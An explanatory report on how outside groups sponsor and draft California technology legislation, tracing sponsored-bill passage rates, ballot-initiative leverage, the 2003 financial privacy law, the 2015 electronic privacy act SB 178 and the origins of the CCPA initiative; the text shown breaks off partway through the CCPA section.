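# Advocacy groups drafting California technology law: SB 1047 compared with the CCPA and other precedents

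## How outside groups get bills written and passed in California

People outside the Legislature had a large part in writing both the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) and Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). The CCPA, which gives residents rights over the personal data that businesses hold about them, was enacted in June 2018, after its backers had collected enough signatures to put their own version before the voters. SB 1047 would have put safety duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. The Legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

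In California, a bill's *sponsor* is the organization or person who brought the proposal to a legislator, often already drafted, and who campaigns for it. The legislator who introduces the bill and controls its amendments is its *author*. In Congress, by contrast, the sponsor is the legislator whose name is on the bill, as Micheli (2024) points out in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*. Companies, unions, cities, state agencies and charities all sponsor bills in California. There is no settled standard for how much work makes a group a sponsor. Legislative staff interviewed by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED for *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself* (2015) gave definitions ranging from bringing the idea and working on the language to merely sharing the lawmaker's priorities.

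### From draft to signature

The outside group sponsoring a bill usually starts with a draft. Ken Cooley, an Assembly member, told KQED that he had not written the wording of a bill he carried in 2015 to loosen limits on the carbon allowances one company may hold. The sponsor, the California Manufacturers and Technology Alliance, had asked technical and legal experts to draft it. A group without such experts can turn to the Legislature's own lawyers, the Office of Legislative Counsel, which the California Board of Psychology's *Definitions of Common Terms* (2018) describes as a nonpartisan agency that drafts proposals and gives confidential legal services. Only legislators and their staff can ask for its help, so a lobbyist has a sympathetic legislator's office make the request. Legislative Counsel then returns an "unbacked" bill, a finished draft that no legislator has yet signed on to author.

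The sponsor can then look for a legislator to introduce the draft. Staffers and lobbyists told KQED that some lobbyists order several versions on one subject and keep them in case an opportunity comes up late in the session. The public sees none of this. When KQED asked Legislative Counsel how many unbacked bills its lawyers had drafted in 2013 and 2014, the office refused even to confirm that records existed.

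A bill's prospects depend partly on its author's party, committee seats and standing with the leadership. Each member can introduce only a limited number of bills, which in 2015 was 40 per two-year session. In *How lobbyists have taken over the legislative process*, a San Jose Mercury News investigation (de Sá, 2010), former Assembly member Joe Canciamilla compared sponsors to a crowd of hawkers, each with a better bill than the last. Once a member agrees to be the author, the bill goes "across the desk", which means that a clerk receives and numbers it, and from then on anyone can read it.

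Policy committees, which specialize by subject, hold the first hearings. Their staff write an analysis that explains the bill, lists supporters and opponents, and names the sponsor if the author has disclosed one. The sponsor supplies background to the staff, writes talking points, recruits letters of support and often leads the testimony. Lawmakers and advocates discussed a bill in public for an average of 32 minutes in 2025, according to CalMatters (2025), a nonprofit news organization that records what legislators say in session.

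Staff analysts can seriously hurt a sponsor's chances at this stage. In 2007–08 the social network MySpace sponsored a bill to help it keep people with certain criminal records off its site. A committee analyst noticed a clause giving the company broad immunity from lawsuits by people it excluded, and wrote of "troubling issues of manipulation of the legislative process". The bill passed the Assembly but died in the Senate. The plumbing manufacturers' bill on testing faucets for lead, however, became law despite an equally hostile analysis and protests from more than 50 health and consumer organizations.

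Opponents can also force changes that the sponsor did not want. In 2026 two local government associations co-wrote AB 1821, a bill to let agencies take longer to answer public records requests and charge hourly fees for some searches (Yu, 2026, *Assembly bill on public records could make California ‘most secretive state’*). A week later Wolffe (2026), in *Fierce opposition tanks plan to restrict access to California government records*, reported that the bill's author had scaled it back but dozens of groups still opposed it.

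A bill that costs the state money goes next to the appropriations committee. The committee puts expensive bills in a "suspense file" and decides on them together, typically twice a year, without debate. The public sees the cost estimate and the outcome, but often no reasons. Sponsors try to influence the decision beforehand by disputing the cost estimate or giving up provisions that raise it.

To pass a floor vote, a bill needs a majority of all members, or 41 votes in the 80-seat Assembly and 21 in the 40-seat Senate. The second house then repeats the process, and if it amends the bill, the first house must vote to approve the changes. Much of the serious bargaining over amendments happens in the last weeks of this process. In 2007, a version of a housing bill that the sports and entertainment company Anschutz wanted appeared in the final days of the session and passed the Assembly at 3:26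 a.m. De Sá reports that the committee's lead staff member had thought the matter was dead. Since a 2016 ballot measure, legislators must publish a bill's final text 72 hours before the last vote, which prevents them from passing new text overnight but still allows late deals.

The governor ordinarily has 12 days to act on a bill, and about a month for the many bills that arrive when the session ends. A bill becomes law if the governor signs it or does nothing. Sponsors and opponents lobby the governor's office throughout, and a bill's author may amend it before it reaches the governor to address the office's objections. Governors vetoed 8% to 16% of the bills sent to them in each year from 2011 to 2022, according to a table in *California Bills* (Micheli, 2023). Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, and the Legislature has not done so since about 1980.

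A sponsor can try again after a veto. In the 2026 session, legislators again passed measures on immigrant students, data centers and public employees' pay that Newsom had already vetoed, according to *Newsom shot down these proposals. They’re back on his desk* (La, 2026).

### What the public can find out

No law or house rule requires anyone to name a bill's sponsor. The author's office may name one on a background form, and committee staff copy it into their analysis, which is the only public label of sponsorship. Lobbyists' quarterly reports list the bills they worked on but not the work they did. Senator Jerry Hill's SB 661 of 2015, on property taxes for aircraft, began in a private meeting. Two participants told KQED that airlines had drafted the language for that meeting. Hill did not list the airlines as sponsors, reasoning that a bill is sponsored only when outsiders control it to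 the end, including which amendments the author accepts.

*Groups as Lawmakers* (Kroeger 2022), the main academic study of sponsored bills, treats listing the sponsor as a strong norm. A 2002 analysis names the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds as a sponsor. When undercover FBI agents wrote two bills in the 1980s as bait for corrupt legislators, the committee analyses named the agents' fictitious companies. Capitol staff and lobbyists gave KQED the opposite impression, that bill authors routinely leave out unpopular groups. Both can be true, since the norm may have weakened after the Mercury News embarrassed legislators in 2010.

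Letters from lobbyists would help show who wanted which change to a bill. CalMatters (2026) reported in March that the letters are public records, but that staff release them only on request and one bill at a time, for more than 2,000 bills a year. The Legislature receives the letters through an online portal and refused to give CalMatters access to it. Two Assembly members, Greg Wallis and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, introduced bills to put the letters online. By May, neither bill had received a hearing, and the Assembly had only just handed over letters from January and early February (CalMatters, 2026). Many of the bills those letters concerned had already changed or died. At least ten other state legislatures post such letters.

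### How often sponsored bills become law

All the published counts depend on those committee analyses.

| Session | Count | Bills listing a sponsor | What became of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–2014 | Kroeger | 40% | Over 60% of enacted bills listed one |
| 2007–08 | de Sá | 39% | Almost half became law, against one in five of the rest |
| 2013–14 | KQED | 15% | 67% became law, against 43% of all bills |

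Kroeger's two shares imply that a bill with a listed sponsor was more than twice as likely to become law as a bill without one, and the Mercury News figures give about the same ratio. KQED's reporters searched 20,214 analyses for variants of the phrase "sponsored by" and took the drop from 39% to 15% as a sign that legislators had stopped naming sponsors after the 2010 articles. Some of the drop may come from the search itself, which would miss an analysis that only put the word "sponsor" after a group's name in the list of supporters. The decline may also be real, since a Sacramento Bee review of the session in between, which survives in Lake Tahoe News' *Interest groups often write legislation*, put the share at 27%.

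Just under half of sponsored bills in 2007–08 became law, according to the Mercury News analysis. KQED mistakenly reported the rate as 60%, which was the share of new laws that had a sponsor, so the rise to 67% that it described was larger than it thought. The rise may mean little, because if legislators continued to name sponsors mainly on uncontroversial bills, the success rate of listed bills would rise by itself. KQED also reported that sponsors concentrated on the less experienced Assembly, where 65% of listed bills began (464 of 712). But the Assembly also introduced 65% of all bills in the two years KQED covered, according to Micheli's table, so the figures don't show that sponsors favored it.

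Kroeger tested the link most thoroughly, by comparing each sponsored bill with an unsponsored one that was similar in measurable ways, such as length, number of cosponsors and whether the author belonged to the majority party. Sponsored bills were still about 40 percentage points more likely to pass. The gap was around 20 points for bills with at least one sponsor that was not a state agency or local government, which is a better guide to what an advocacy group or company can expect. Kroeger also tested whether the gap could be explained by failed bills that had sponsors but were counted as unsponsored, by randomly reclassifying failed unsponsored bills as sponsored. Reclassifying 15% of them cut the gap from 44 points to 28, and it disappeared only when half were reclassified.

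Even so, sponsored bills may pass more often for reasons other than sponsorship. Sponsors choose their bills, and a lobbyist with a reputation to protect won't spend a year on a hopeless one. Sponsors also look for legislative authors who know how to pass bills. Many unsponsored bills are placeholders or gestures that nobody intends to push, which lowers the passage rate of the comparison group. Matching can account for a bill's length and its author's party, but not for how controversial the idea was before the bill was drafted. Listed support and opposition partly capture this. Among Assembly bills of 2011–12, listed opposition was associated with about two-thirds lower odds of passage and listed support with nearly four times the odds. Sponsorship was still associated with passage when Kroeger controlled for both.

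These rates are also a weak guide to the CCPA or SB 1047. Of the roughly 8,500 Assembly bills from 2009 to 2014 that Kroeger sorted by subject, 69 concerned technology. Most sponsored bills are small in scope, and few put a governor in the middle of a dispute between a national industry and its critics.

### Why legislators take outside drafts

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, a 2006 article by Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff of the University of Michigan, offers an account of lobbying that fits the California evidence rather well. A cruder explanation is money. Senator Ron Calderon, who carried the faucet bill, received $13,900 from the plumbing manufacturers' institute and its members during that term.

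One theory of lobbying starts from the legislator's shortage of time and staff. A member who cares about both schools and privacy has less time for one when working on the other. A lobbyist who arrives with a draft, research and a list of likely votes reduces the work needed on privacy, so the member can get more done on it without changing any opinion. If this is right, lobbyists will mostly help legislators who already agree with them, because an opponent has no use for the help. An aide to Assembly member Ed Chau, who carried 14 sponsored bills in 2013–14, described sponsors in much the same way, as groups that "share similar priorities".

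Kroeger's results also suggest that sponsored bills supply knowledge new legislators lack. Legislators carry fewer of these bills as they gain experience, and term limits keep bringing in newcomers. Sponsorship by state agencies and cities is more strongly linked to passage than sponsorship by other groups, even though agency and city lobbyists are not allowed to give to campaigns, so contributions cannot fully explain why sponsored bills pass. Critics such as Jessica Levinson, a professor at Loyola Law School, accept much of this description but object that legislators are handing their work to people the public cannot see.

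This kind of subsidy gets a bill an author and carries it through committees where few people oppose it. It helps much less against an organized industry or an unconvinced governor. To overcome either, a sponsor needs leverage, meaning something it can credibly do to opponents or officials if the bill fails.

### Going to the voters instead

Outside groups' strongest source of leverage in California is the initiative, a proposed law that goes to voters, bypassing the Legislature and the governor, if its backers collect enough signatures. Backers file the text with the attorney general, who writes a title and summary. They then have 180 days to collect signatures equal to 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, or 8% for a constitutional amendment. For an ordinary statute in 2026, that meant 546,651 valid signatures. Campaigns mostly pay people to gather them. At an assumed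 $10 per signature, the minimum would cost about $5.5 million. Backers also have to pay for extra signatures, because officials reject invalid ones, and for the campaign to win votes.

Until 2014 the ballot initiative was a clumsy bargaining tool because backers could not withdraw a measure after turning in their signatures, even if the Legislature had since passed what they wanted, as the League of Women Voters of California's *Ballot Initiative Transparency Act Heads to Governor* explains. They lost the ability to offer a withdrawal just when their threat was most credible. Senate leader Darrell Steinberg's SB 1253, which Governor Jerry Brown signed in September 2014, lets backers withdraw an initiative until it qualifies for the ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *California Senate Bill 1253 (2014)*. The secretary of state certifies qualified measures 131 days before the election, so a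 campaign can gather all its signatures and still negotiate until late June. The law also created a 30-day public review in which backers may correct their text, and it requires legislative committees to hold a hearing once a campaign reports a quarter of the required signatures.

A second reason for opponents to settle is that initiative statutes are harder to amend. The Legislature can amend an ordinary statute the following year by majority vote, but the state constitution requires voter approval to change a statute passed by initiative, unless the initiative itself allows amendment without it. A company could therefore be bound by a badly drafted initiative for a long time. The rule can also hurt the backers, whose own mistakes may be just as hard to fix.

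Few California ballot initiatives become law. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, reports that 2,152 initiatives have been filed since the process began in 1911. Of these, 401 (19%) reached the ballot, and voters passed 35% of the 401, or about 140 laws and constitutional amendments. That is 6.5% of filings. Most of the others failed at the signature stage, where groups without money tend to stop. Filing costs little, and some backers file several versions of one idea, so the 6.5% understates the chances of a campaign that has the money to finish. The count also treats initiatives that backers withdrew in exchange for a bill as ones that never reached the ballot, although getting the bill may have been the whole point of filing.

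## 2001 to 2015: two privacy campaigns that failed repeatedly before winning

A law school's archive of state initiatives lists the California Financial Privacy Act of 2003 as "Failed to Qualify" (*Consumer Information Privacy. Initiative Statute*, 2003), but its backers had far more signatures than they needed. They never submitted them because, the day before the filing deadline, the Legislature passed a financial privacy bill after rejecting versions of it for years.

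The dispute began with a 1999 federal law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which lowered the barriers between banks, insurers and securities firms. It let companies with a common owner, known as affiliates, share customers' records with each other without asking the customers. Before sharing records with an outside firm, a company only had to give customers a chance to object, an arrangement called opt-out. Consumer groups in California wanted opt-in, under which a company may share nothing until the customer agrees. The act let states pass stricter rules, but an older federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, limited how states could regulate sharing between affiliates.

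### Four years of defeats

The Assembly's banking committee killed a privacy bill by Sheila Kuehl in 2000 and another by Hannah-Beth Jackson in May 2001. Jackson's bill got five of the six votes it needed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Committee Kills Bill to Protect Consumer Data*, the Assembly speaker had appointed a substitute member just for that hearing. The substitute abstained after both sides lobbied them through a one-hour recess.

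Senator Jackie Speier's SB 773 failed on the Assembly floor in September 2001, when 32 members voted for it, 26 voted against and 22 did not vote, according to BenefitsPRO's *California Assembly Kills Privacy Bill* (2001). Because the bill needed 41 votes, abstaining had the same effect as voting no, and it was probably more comfortable than opposing a bill that about 90% of the public favored, by its supporters' polling. Speier blamed Governor Gray Davis, who had proposed a milder version in the closing days. Davis's office denied lobbying against Speier's bill.

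On the last day of the 2002 session the bill lost again, by 34 votes to 36, according to *Financial Privacy Law Killed in California, Supporters Vow to Try Again* (2002) in CU Times, a credit union trade paper. The Los Angeles Times' *Financial Privacy Bill Signed* later reported that it fell three votes short of the 41 it needed. Members who had opposed Speier then passed a rival bill with no limits on affiliates, 49 to 12. The rival bill got one vote in the Senate.

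Meanwhile, Speier had won over one part of the industry. The California Credit Union League opposed the 2001 bill because credit unions buy from outside firms many of the services that large banks get from affiliates, so stricter rules for outside firms would have favored the banks. Speier rewrote the bill to treat affiliates and outside financial partners alike, and the league switched to supporting it in 2002, but the bill still failed.

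The next bill, SB 1, passed the Senate 23 to 6 in March 2003. Governor Davis endorsed it in June after Speier accepted amendments he wanted. On June 17 it got three of the seven votes it needed in the Assembly banking committee. Four members voted no and five did not vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Consumer Privacy Bill Rejected*. Speier revised the bill and tried again on July 8, but got the same three votes. CU Times' *Financial Privacy Bill Revived, Killed by California Assembly Committee* (2003) reported that banks, insurers and securities firms had spent more than $20 million since 2000 to stop such legislation.

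### The signatures nobody filed

Chris Larsen, chief executive of the online lender E-Loan, had promised after the 2002 defeat to take the issue to the voters. His partners in the campaign, Californians for Privacy Now, included the retirees' organization AARP, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Consumers Union and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. Their initiative was stricter than SB 1. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2003), which reviews initiatives for the state, it required opt-in consent for sharing with both affiliates and outside firms, and it covered banks, check cashers, accountants and car dealers that lease vehicles.

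The initiative also let the Legislature amend it later by a simple majority with the governor's signature. That spared the banks the usual danger of an initiative, a text that only another public vote can change, but they still faced stricter rules and a campaign that the Ventura County Star's *Banks, insurance companies reluctantly OK privacy bill* expected to cost tens of millions of dollars.

Gathering the signatures cost little by comparison. The Ventura County Star put Larsen's spending at $700,000, while the Los Angeles Times' *Consumer Privacy Bill Is Urged* put it at nearly $1 million. The campaign collected a little over 600,000 signatures, at between $1.20 and $1.70 each, and needed about 373,000 valid ones.

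In 2003, backers could not withdraw an initiative after turning in its petitions, so Larsen held on to his. The last day to file for the March 2004 ballot was Wednesday, August 20. Legislators were due back from their summer recess on Monday, August 18, and Larsen gave them until Tuesday night to pass a bill.

Speier, the campaign's steering committee and industry representatives began talks in early August and announced a deal on August 14. The Sacramento Bee's *Groups, lawmakers cut financial privacy deal* reported that the Securities Industry Association, the California Bankers Association and an insurers' group, the Personal Insurance Federation of California, had moved from opposing the bill to neutrality, while other members of the industry's coalition were still consulting. The following Monday, three Assembly committees approved the bill and the full Assembly passed it 76 to 1. Ellen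 Corbett, a longtime supporter who sat on the committees involved, told reporters she had voted for it six times that day, according to the Tri-Valley Herald's *Assembly passes privacy bill*. The Senate agreed on Tuesday, and Californians for Privacy Now's *California Legislature Enacts Toughest Financial Privacy Protections In The Nation* (2003) announced the end of the initiative campaign. Davis signed the bill on August 27.

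### Why the banks settled

James Clark of the California Bankers Association denied that the initiative had pushed the banks into a deal. He said they had wanted legislation from the start and were ready to pay for a ballot fight. But the industry had spent three years defeating legislation. Jackson, who had carried the 2001 bill, said the industry would never have given in without the initiative. Gail Hillebrand, a Consumers Union attorney who took part in the talks, attributed the timing to the need to "fish or cut bait on the initiative".

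That summer the state also scheduled an election for October 7 on whether to recall Davis, who badly wanted popular bills to sign. The recall can explain his energy, and perhaps some Democratic votes, but his support alone had not been enough, since he had already endorsed SB 1 before the committee rejected it in June and again in July.

A federal judge had also ruled in July that the Fair Credit Reporting Act overrode the affiliate provisions of three local privacy ordinances. *California Enacts Restrictive Financial Privacy Law* (2003), a memo from the law firm Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering to its financial clients, gives the ruling as one reason for the settlement, because companies could more easily accept a state law if a court was likely to strike out a key provision. But the same federal statute threatened the initiative, so the ruling also made losing at the ballot less damaging and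 can't by itself explain why the banks preferred a bill to a ballot fight. The bill also gave them a single state rule in place of all local ordinances on financial privacy.

The committee votes are better evidence of the initiative's effect, because they show when it did not work. The committee voted the bill down in mid-June, when the campaign had about 200,000 signatures, and again in early July, when it had a little over 300,000. Fred Main, who led the opposition for the California Chamber of Commerce, suggested in June that Speier's allies had used the initiative as leverage and were probably surprised that the committee ignored it. The industry's largest groups dropped their opposition only when the campaign had a comfortable surplus of signatures and six days left to file them.

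### What the compromise gave up, and what the courts took

| Sharing customer data with | The initiative | SB 1 as signed | After the lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside nonfinancial companies | Opt-in | Opt-in | Opt-in |
| Outside financial companies, for joint marketing | Opt-in | Opt-out | Opt-out |
| Most affiliates | Opt-in | Opt-out | Opt-out, except for credit report information |
| Closely tied affiliates | Opt-in | No consent needed | No consent needed |

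An affiliate counted as closely tied if it was wholly owned, had the same regulator, worked in the same line of business and used the same brand. A bank could therefore share records freely with a sister bank of the same name, but had to let customers opt out before sharing records with its insurance arm. The law took effect on July 1, 2004, six months later than planned. Companies that broke it negligently faced penalties of up to $2,500 per violation and $500,000 in total. The total was not capped for intentional violations.

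The Foundation for Taxpayer and Consumer Rights, which wanted the initiative to go ahead, called the deal half a loaf. Consumers Union's Betsy Imholz said in Californians for Privacy Now's *Major Breakthrough in California Campaign to Win Financial Privacy Protections* (2003) that the bill was essentially what the coalition had asked for earlier in the year. Both descriptions are fair, because the exemption for closely tied affiliates dated from Davis's June amendments, before the committee votes, and the August changes were small. Larsen's signatures got the already softened bill passed but hardly moved its text toward the initiative.

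Congress renewed the federal limits on state law late in 2003, and according to the Congressional Research Service, the debate record shows awareness that they would override California's new law. Although the industry had been neutral in the Legislature, three national associations of banks and financial companies sued in April 2004 over the affiliate rules alone. A district judge sided with California that June. A year later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that states could not regulate affiliates' exchange of credit report information, and the district judge then struck out the whole affiliate opt-out. In September 2008 the Ninth Circuit restored part of it by two votes to one. Writing for the majority in *American Bankers Association v. Lockyer*, Graber (2008) reasoned that legislators would have preferred a narrower rule to none. The Supreme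 Court declined to hear the case in June 2009.

Federal law defines credit report information as information that bears on a person's creditworthiness, character or way of living and that companies use, or expect to use, to decide on credit, insurance or jobs. Customers lost their say over how affiliates share it. They kept their say over other records, although WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Partially Reinstates California Financial Privacy Law's Affiliate Sharing Opt Out* warned that it would not always be clear which records those were. This narrowed the limits on affiliate sharing, which Hillebrand had called "the heart of the bill". The same federal statute would have applied to the initiative's affiliate rule, so going to the voters probably wouldn't have saved it. The banks never challenged the opt-in rule for outside companies.

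### How a threatened initiative moves a legislature

The political scientist Elisabeth Gerber had modeled this kind of bargaining before Larsen tried it. Her *Are Legislators Afraid of Initiatives?* (1993) treats policy as a point on a line. The legislature has a favorite point, and so does the median voter, who has half the electorate on either side. If legislators pass a law far from the median voter's point, an interest group can propose an initiative that most voters like better, but it will do so only if the likely gain is worth more than the campaign costs. Legislators who expect this move the law just far enough toward the voters that a campaign is no longer worth the cost. Policy changes even though no initiative reaches the ballot. The legislature can stay further from the voters where signatures are expensive to gather, and the threat changes nothing where the legislature already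 agrees with them.

Larsen and the banks couldn't be sure who would win. The simplest form of the theory leaves out this uncertainty by assuming that everyone knows what voters want, so nobody fights a losing campaign. The illustration below includes it as a probability, using invented numbers.

Let policy run from 0 (no privacy protection) to 100 (the strictest). Current law is at 10 and the initiative would move it to 90. The initiative has a 60% chance of winning, and a campaign costs each side the equivalent of 10 points. Both sides care only about the average result. A public vote produces, on average,

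0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 10 = 58.

A campaign would get the backers an average result of 58 but cost them 10 points, so they accept any bill at 48 or above. The opponents want a low number. A campaign would cost them 10 points too, which makes it as bad for them as a law at 68, so they accept any bill up to 68. Both sides prefer any bill between 48 and 68 to a campaign.

At a 20% chance of winning, the average result is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10 = 26, and the settlement range falls to 16 through 36. The range is still 20 points wide because its width equals the two sides' combined campaign costs, which they save by settling. But the best bill the backers could now get, at 36, is worse for them than the worst one they would have accepted before.

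Signatures affect the odds that an initiative becomes law. If voters would pass an initiative 60% of the time, but it has only a one-in-three chance of reaching the ballot, it has a 20% chance of becoming law. The Assembly banking committee may have made roughly that judgment in June 2003. If there is no initiative, a failed bill leaves the law at 10, and opponents who care only about policy have no reason to accept anything higher.

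Gerber's *Legislative Response to the Threat of Popular Initiatives* (1996) tested the theory on laws requiring a parent's consent for a teenager's abortion. In states with initiatives, these laws followed the median voter's opinion more closely than in other states. According to Wikisum's *Gerber*, a set of graduate students' notes on the article, states that required more signatures were also less likely to have such a law. This fits the idea that expensive initiatives frighten legislators less.

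The evidence is weak in places. The opinion figures came from polls of 55 to 107 people per state. The test covers a single issue and compares states with each other, so it cannot show that any legislature responded to a particular threat. States that adopted the initiative a century ago may also differ from the rest in other ways. The model treats the legislature as one actor, but a 12-member committee stopped SB 1 even though the Senate and the governor supported it.

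In *Disentangling the Direct and Indirect Effects of the Initiative Process*, Matsusaka (2012) examined nine issues across the 50 states, including term limits, the death penalty and same-sex marriage. States that allow initiatives were 16 percentage points more likely than others to have the policy most residents wanted. The gap was 35 points where voters had passed an initiative on the issue and 9 where the initiative was available but no measure had passed. Matsusaka concluded that the threat of an initiative affects policy, but much less than an actual vote does. However, the difference between the two effects fell just short of statistical significance, and the evidence for the larger one depended heavily on term limits.

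The 9 points are also an average over many places where nobody had collected signatures, so they probably understate what a campaign with 600,000 can do. Lopsided opinion seems to matter a great deal. On issues where at least 80% of the public took one side, 82% of initiative states followed the majority, compared with 46% of other states. Financial privacy was such an issue if the supporters' polls were right. Matsusaka also points out that legislators who misjudge public opinion may give in to a group whose views are further from the voters' than their own.

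### Police searches of electronic records, 2011 to 2015

The civil liberties groups that tried to make California police get warrants for electronic records had no ballot initiative to use as leverage. Their bills passed the Legislature easily, but Governor Jerry Brown vetoed one in each of three consecutive years.

Senator Mark Leno carried the bills. The California Supreme Court had upheld an officer's search of an arrested man's text messages. Leno's 2011 bill, SB 914, would have required a warrant to search the phone of someone under arrest. The Assembly passed it unanimously, but Governor Brown vetoed it, saying courts were "better suited" to settle such questions, according to CalWatchdog's *Tech giants back privacy bill*.

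The ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sponsored the 2012 bill, SB 1434, which covered location data. It passed the Assembly 63 to 11 and the Senate 33 to 3, according to the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2012). Brown vetoed it, writing that it did not strike "the right balance" between police work and privacy. Both margins were large enough to override the veto, but the Legislature did not. Brown signed a rival bill, AB 2055, sponsored by the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office. EFF complained that AB 2055 allowed police to apply for a warrant before putting a GPS device on a car but did not require one. In 2013 Brown vetoed a third bill, which covered email held by internet companies. Prosecutors had opposed both that bill and SB 1434.

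The fourth attempt, SB 178, the California Electronic Communications Privacy Act, was more ambitious than the earlier ones. It covered phones, email, location and metadata (the records of who contacted whom, when and where) in one bill. EFF, the ACLU and the California Newspaper Publishers Association sponsored it. The California Senate Rules Committee's *Bill Analysis* (2015) lists only the ACLU and the publishers as the bill's source, which shows that official sponsorship labels can be unreliable.

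SB 178 requires police to get a warrant, or one of a few other court orders, before taking messages and related data from a service provider or searching a device. They do not need one if the person holding the device consents, if someone is in danger of death or serious injury, or if they are trying to return a lost phone. They must notify the person whose data they obtain, although a judge can delay the notice for renewable periods of 90 days. The law also covers cell-site simulators, which imitate phone towers to collect data from nearby phones.

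After the vetoes, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled in *Riley v. California* (2014) that police need a warrant to search the phone of a person they arrest. Brown had said in 2011 that courts should decide this question. The sponsors based their case on the ruling, and in a February letter to Leno, EFF (2015) described the bill as applying the spirit of *Riley* to other kinds of digital information.

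Leno also had a Republican joint author, Senator Joel Anderson, who had proposed barring California from helping the National Security Agency (NSA) with warrantless surveillance. Anderson's help probably mattered more than it would have on an ordinary bill, because SB 178 needed two-thirds of each house, more votes than the Democrats had. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 in June and the Assembly 57 to 13 in September, three votes above the Assembly's 54-vote minimum. But Brown had vetoed the 2012 location bill even though it won more Assembly votes than SB 178, so bipartisan support alone can't explain why SB 178 became law.

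Google, Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and Twitter backed SB 178. These companies receive the demands for data, and in return for their support the bill gave them one rule for every online service, the right to ask a court to cancel an improper warrant, and protection from lawsuits when they comply with a proper one. Chris Conley of the ACLU of Northern California attributed their interest to the NSA surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, which had damaged customers' trust in online companies. *California Leads on Electronic Privacy. Other States Must Follow* (Conley 2015) puts the companies' financial loss from the surveillance at tens of billions of dollars. Conley also credited Snowden with changing public opinion, which may be right, but Brown vetoed the email bill in the autumn of 2013, months after the first disclosures.

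The police were the last to change their position. Conley wrote that in 2015 they negotiated over particular objections instead of rejecting the whole idea, and the sponsors made concessions in the Assembly. The earlier version limited each warrant to the information necessary for its purpose, while the amended version requires the warrant to describe what police may seize and requires unrelated information to be sealed. The earlier version also barred illegally obtained data from every criminal, civil and administrative proceeding, but under the amended version a party to a case has to ask the court to suppress it. Other amendments preserved investigators' power to subpoena basic subscriber information and made clear that a person who receives a message may choose to give it to the police.

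Leno amended the bill on August 28. Three days later the California District Attorneys Association withdrew its opposition in a short letter from its legislative director. The letter, *SB 178* (Hoffman, 2015), thanked Leno for addressing the prosecutors' concerns but named no particular change. The associations of sheriffs and police chiefs also became neutral. The San Diego police officers' union, which represents more than 1,850 officers, endorsed the bill. *Support SB 178* (San Diego Police Officers Association, 2015) praised it for setting out a clear process for agencies that want electronic data.

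Brown signed SB 178 on October 8, 2015. Of the differences from the vetoed bills, *Riley* and the police groups' neutrality most closely match his objections. *Riley* addressed his 2011 veto message, and the police groups' neutrality addressed the 2012 one. The companies' support and Snowden's disclosures may have helped bring the police groups into negotiations. All of these changes came within the same few years, and one success after three vetoes is too little evidence to tell how much each contributed.

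## 2016 to 2020: the California Consumer Privacy Act and the ballot measures behind it

SB 178 limited what the police could take from internet companies, but it left the companies free to collect and sell the same information. Attempts to change that had failed. In 2013 Assembly member Bonnie Lowenthal proposed a bill to let Californians find out what businesses did with their data, but it never got out of committee. Steve Peace, a former state senator, proposed a ballot initiative that year to make it easier to sue over exposed personal data, but he dropped it after the Legislative Analyst projected large costs to the state. According to Gizmodo's *California Has 48 Hours to Pass This Privacy Bill or Else*, Facebook, Google, Verizon and several other companies gave almost $100,000 to the Committee to Protect California Jobs, a group formed to fight Peace's measure. In 2018 the same committee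 raised about twenty times as much to fight the initiative that led to the CCPA.

### Who wrote the initiative

The idea came from Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco real estate developer, and Rick Arney, a friend who worked in finance. A Google engineer had told Mactaggart at a party that people would be alarmed to learn how much the company knew about them, and he and Arney discussed it on walks in their neighborhood. In March 2016 Mactaggart met Mary Stone Ross, a lawyer who had worked as a CIA analyst and for the House Intelligence Committee. Jezebel's *How a Woman Disappears From the History Books* reports that Ross worked full time as the paid president of their political committee, Californians for Consumer Privacy, while Mactaggart and Arney took no pay.

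The three spent about 18 months on research before they began drafting in the summer of 2017. They hired a lawyer to help with the text, and Chris Hoofnagle, a privacy law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, advised them from early on. That fall they paid Ashkan Soltani, a technologist, to help edit a second draft and get the technical details right.

The campaign got more free advice when the Legislative Analyst's Office reviewed the version it had filed in September 2017, and businesses and privacy groups both commented. Mactaggart told a US Senate committee that the office's suggestions were so good that the campaign rewrote the measure and filed it again in mid-October (*Testimony of Alastair Mactaggart*, 2018). Some of the industry's criticism may therefore have improved a measure it wanted to stop.

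The founders later disagreed about who deserved credit. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) interviewed them in the summer of 2018 and reported that Ross did most of the work on the first draft. Mactaggart told Jezebel that Ross had been a paid employee carrying out someone else's idea. In the October 2018 testimony, Mactaggart wrote that "we began drafting" the measure, but five months later wrote "I began drafting" in *Testimony of Alastair Mactaggart* (2019). Either way, one person's money paid for the legal and technical skill that a trade association would normally supply.

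Mactaggart chose the ballot because large companies' influence made a fix through the legislature unlikely. He told senators in 2019 that a simple ballot question might be one that no amount of money could defeat.

### What it required and what it cost

The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2017-039* (2017) summarizes the second version. It applied to businesses that had at least $50 million in annual revenue, sold data on 100,000 or more people or devices a year, or made at least half their revenue from selling personal information. Customers could ask which kinds of information a business had collected about them and which outside companies had received it, and could tell the business to stop selling it. A business could not charge customers more or give them worse service for using these rights.

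The measure let people sue a business that sold their information after being told to stop, or lost it in a breach caused by poor security. They could seek at least $1,000 per violation, and as much as $3,000 if it was knowing or willful, without proving any harm. Existing law required them to show an injury such as a financial loss, which people whose data a broker has sold can rarely do. The attorney general and local prosecutors could seek up to $7,500 for each intentional violation, and an insider with evidence could sue in the attorney general's place if the attorney general declined to.

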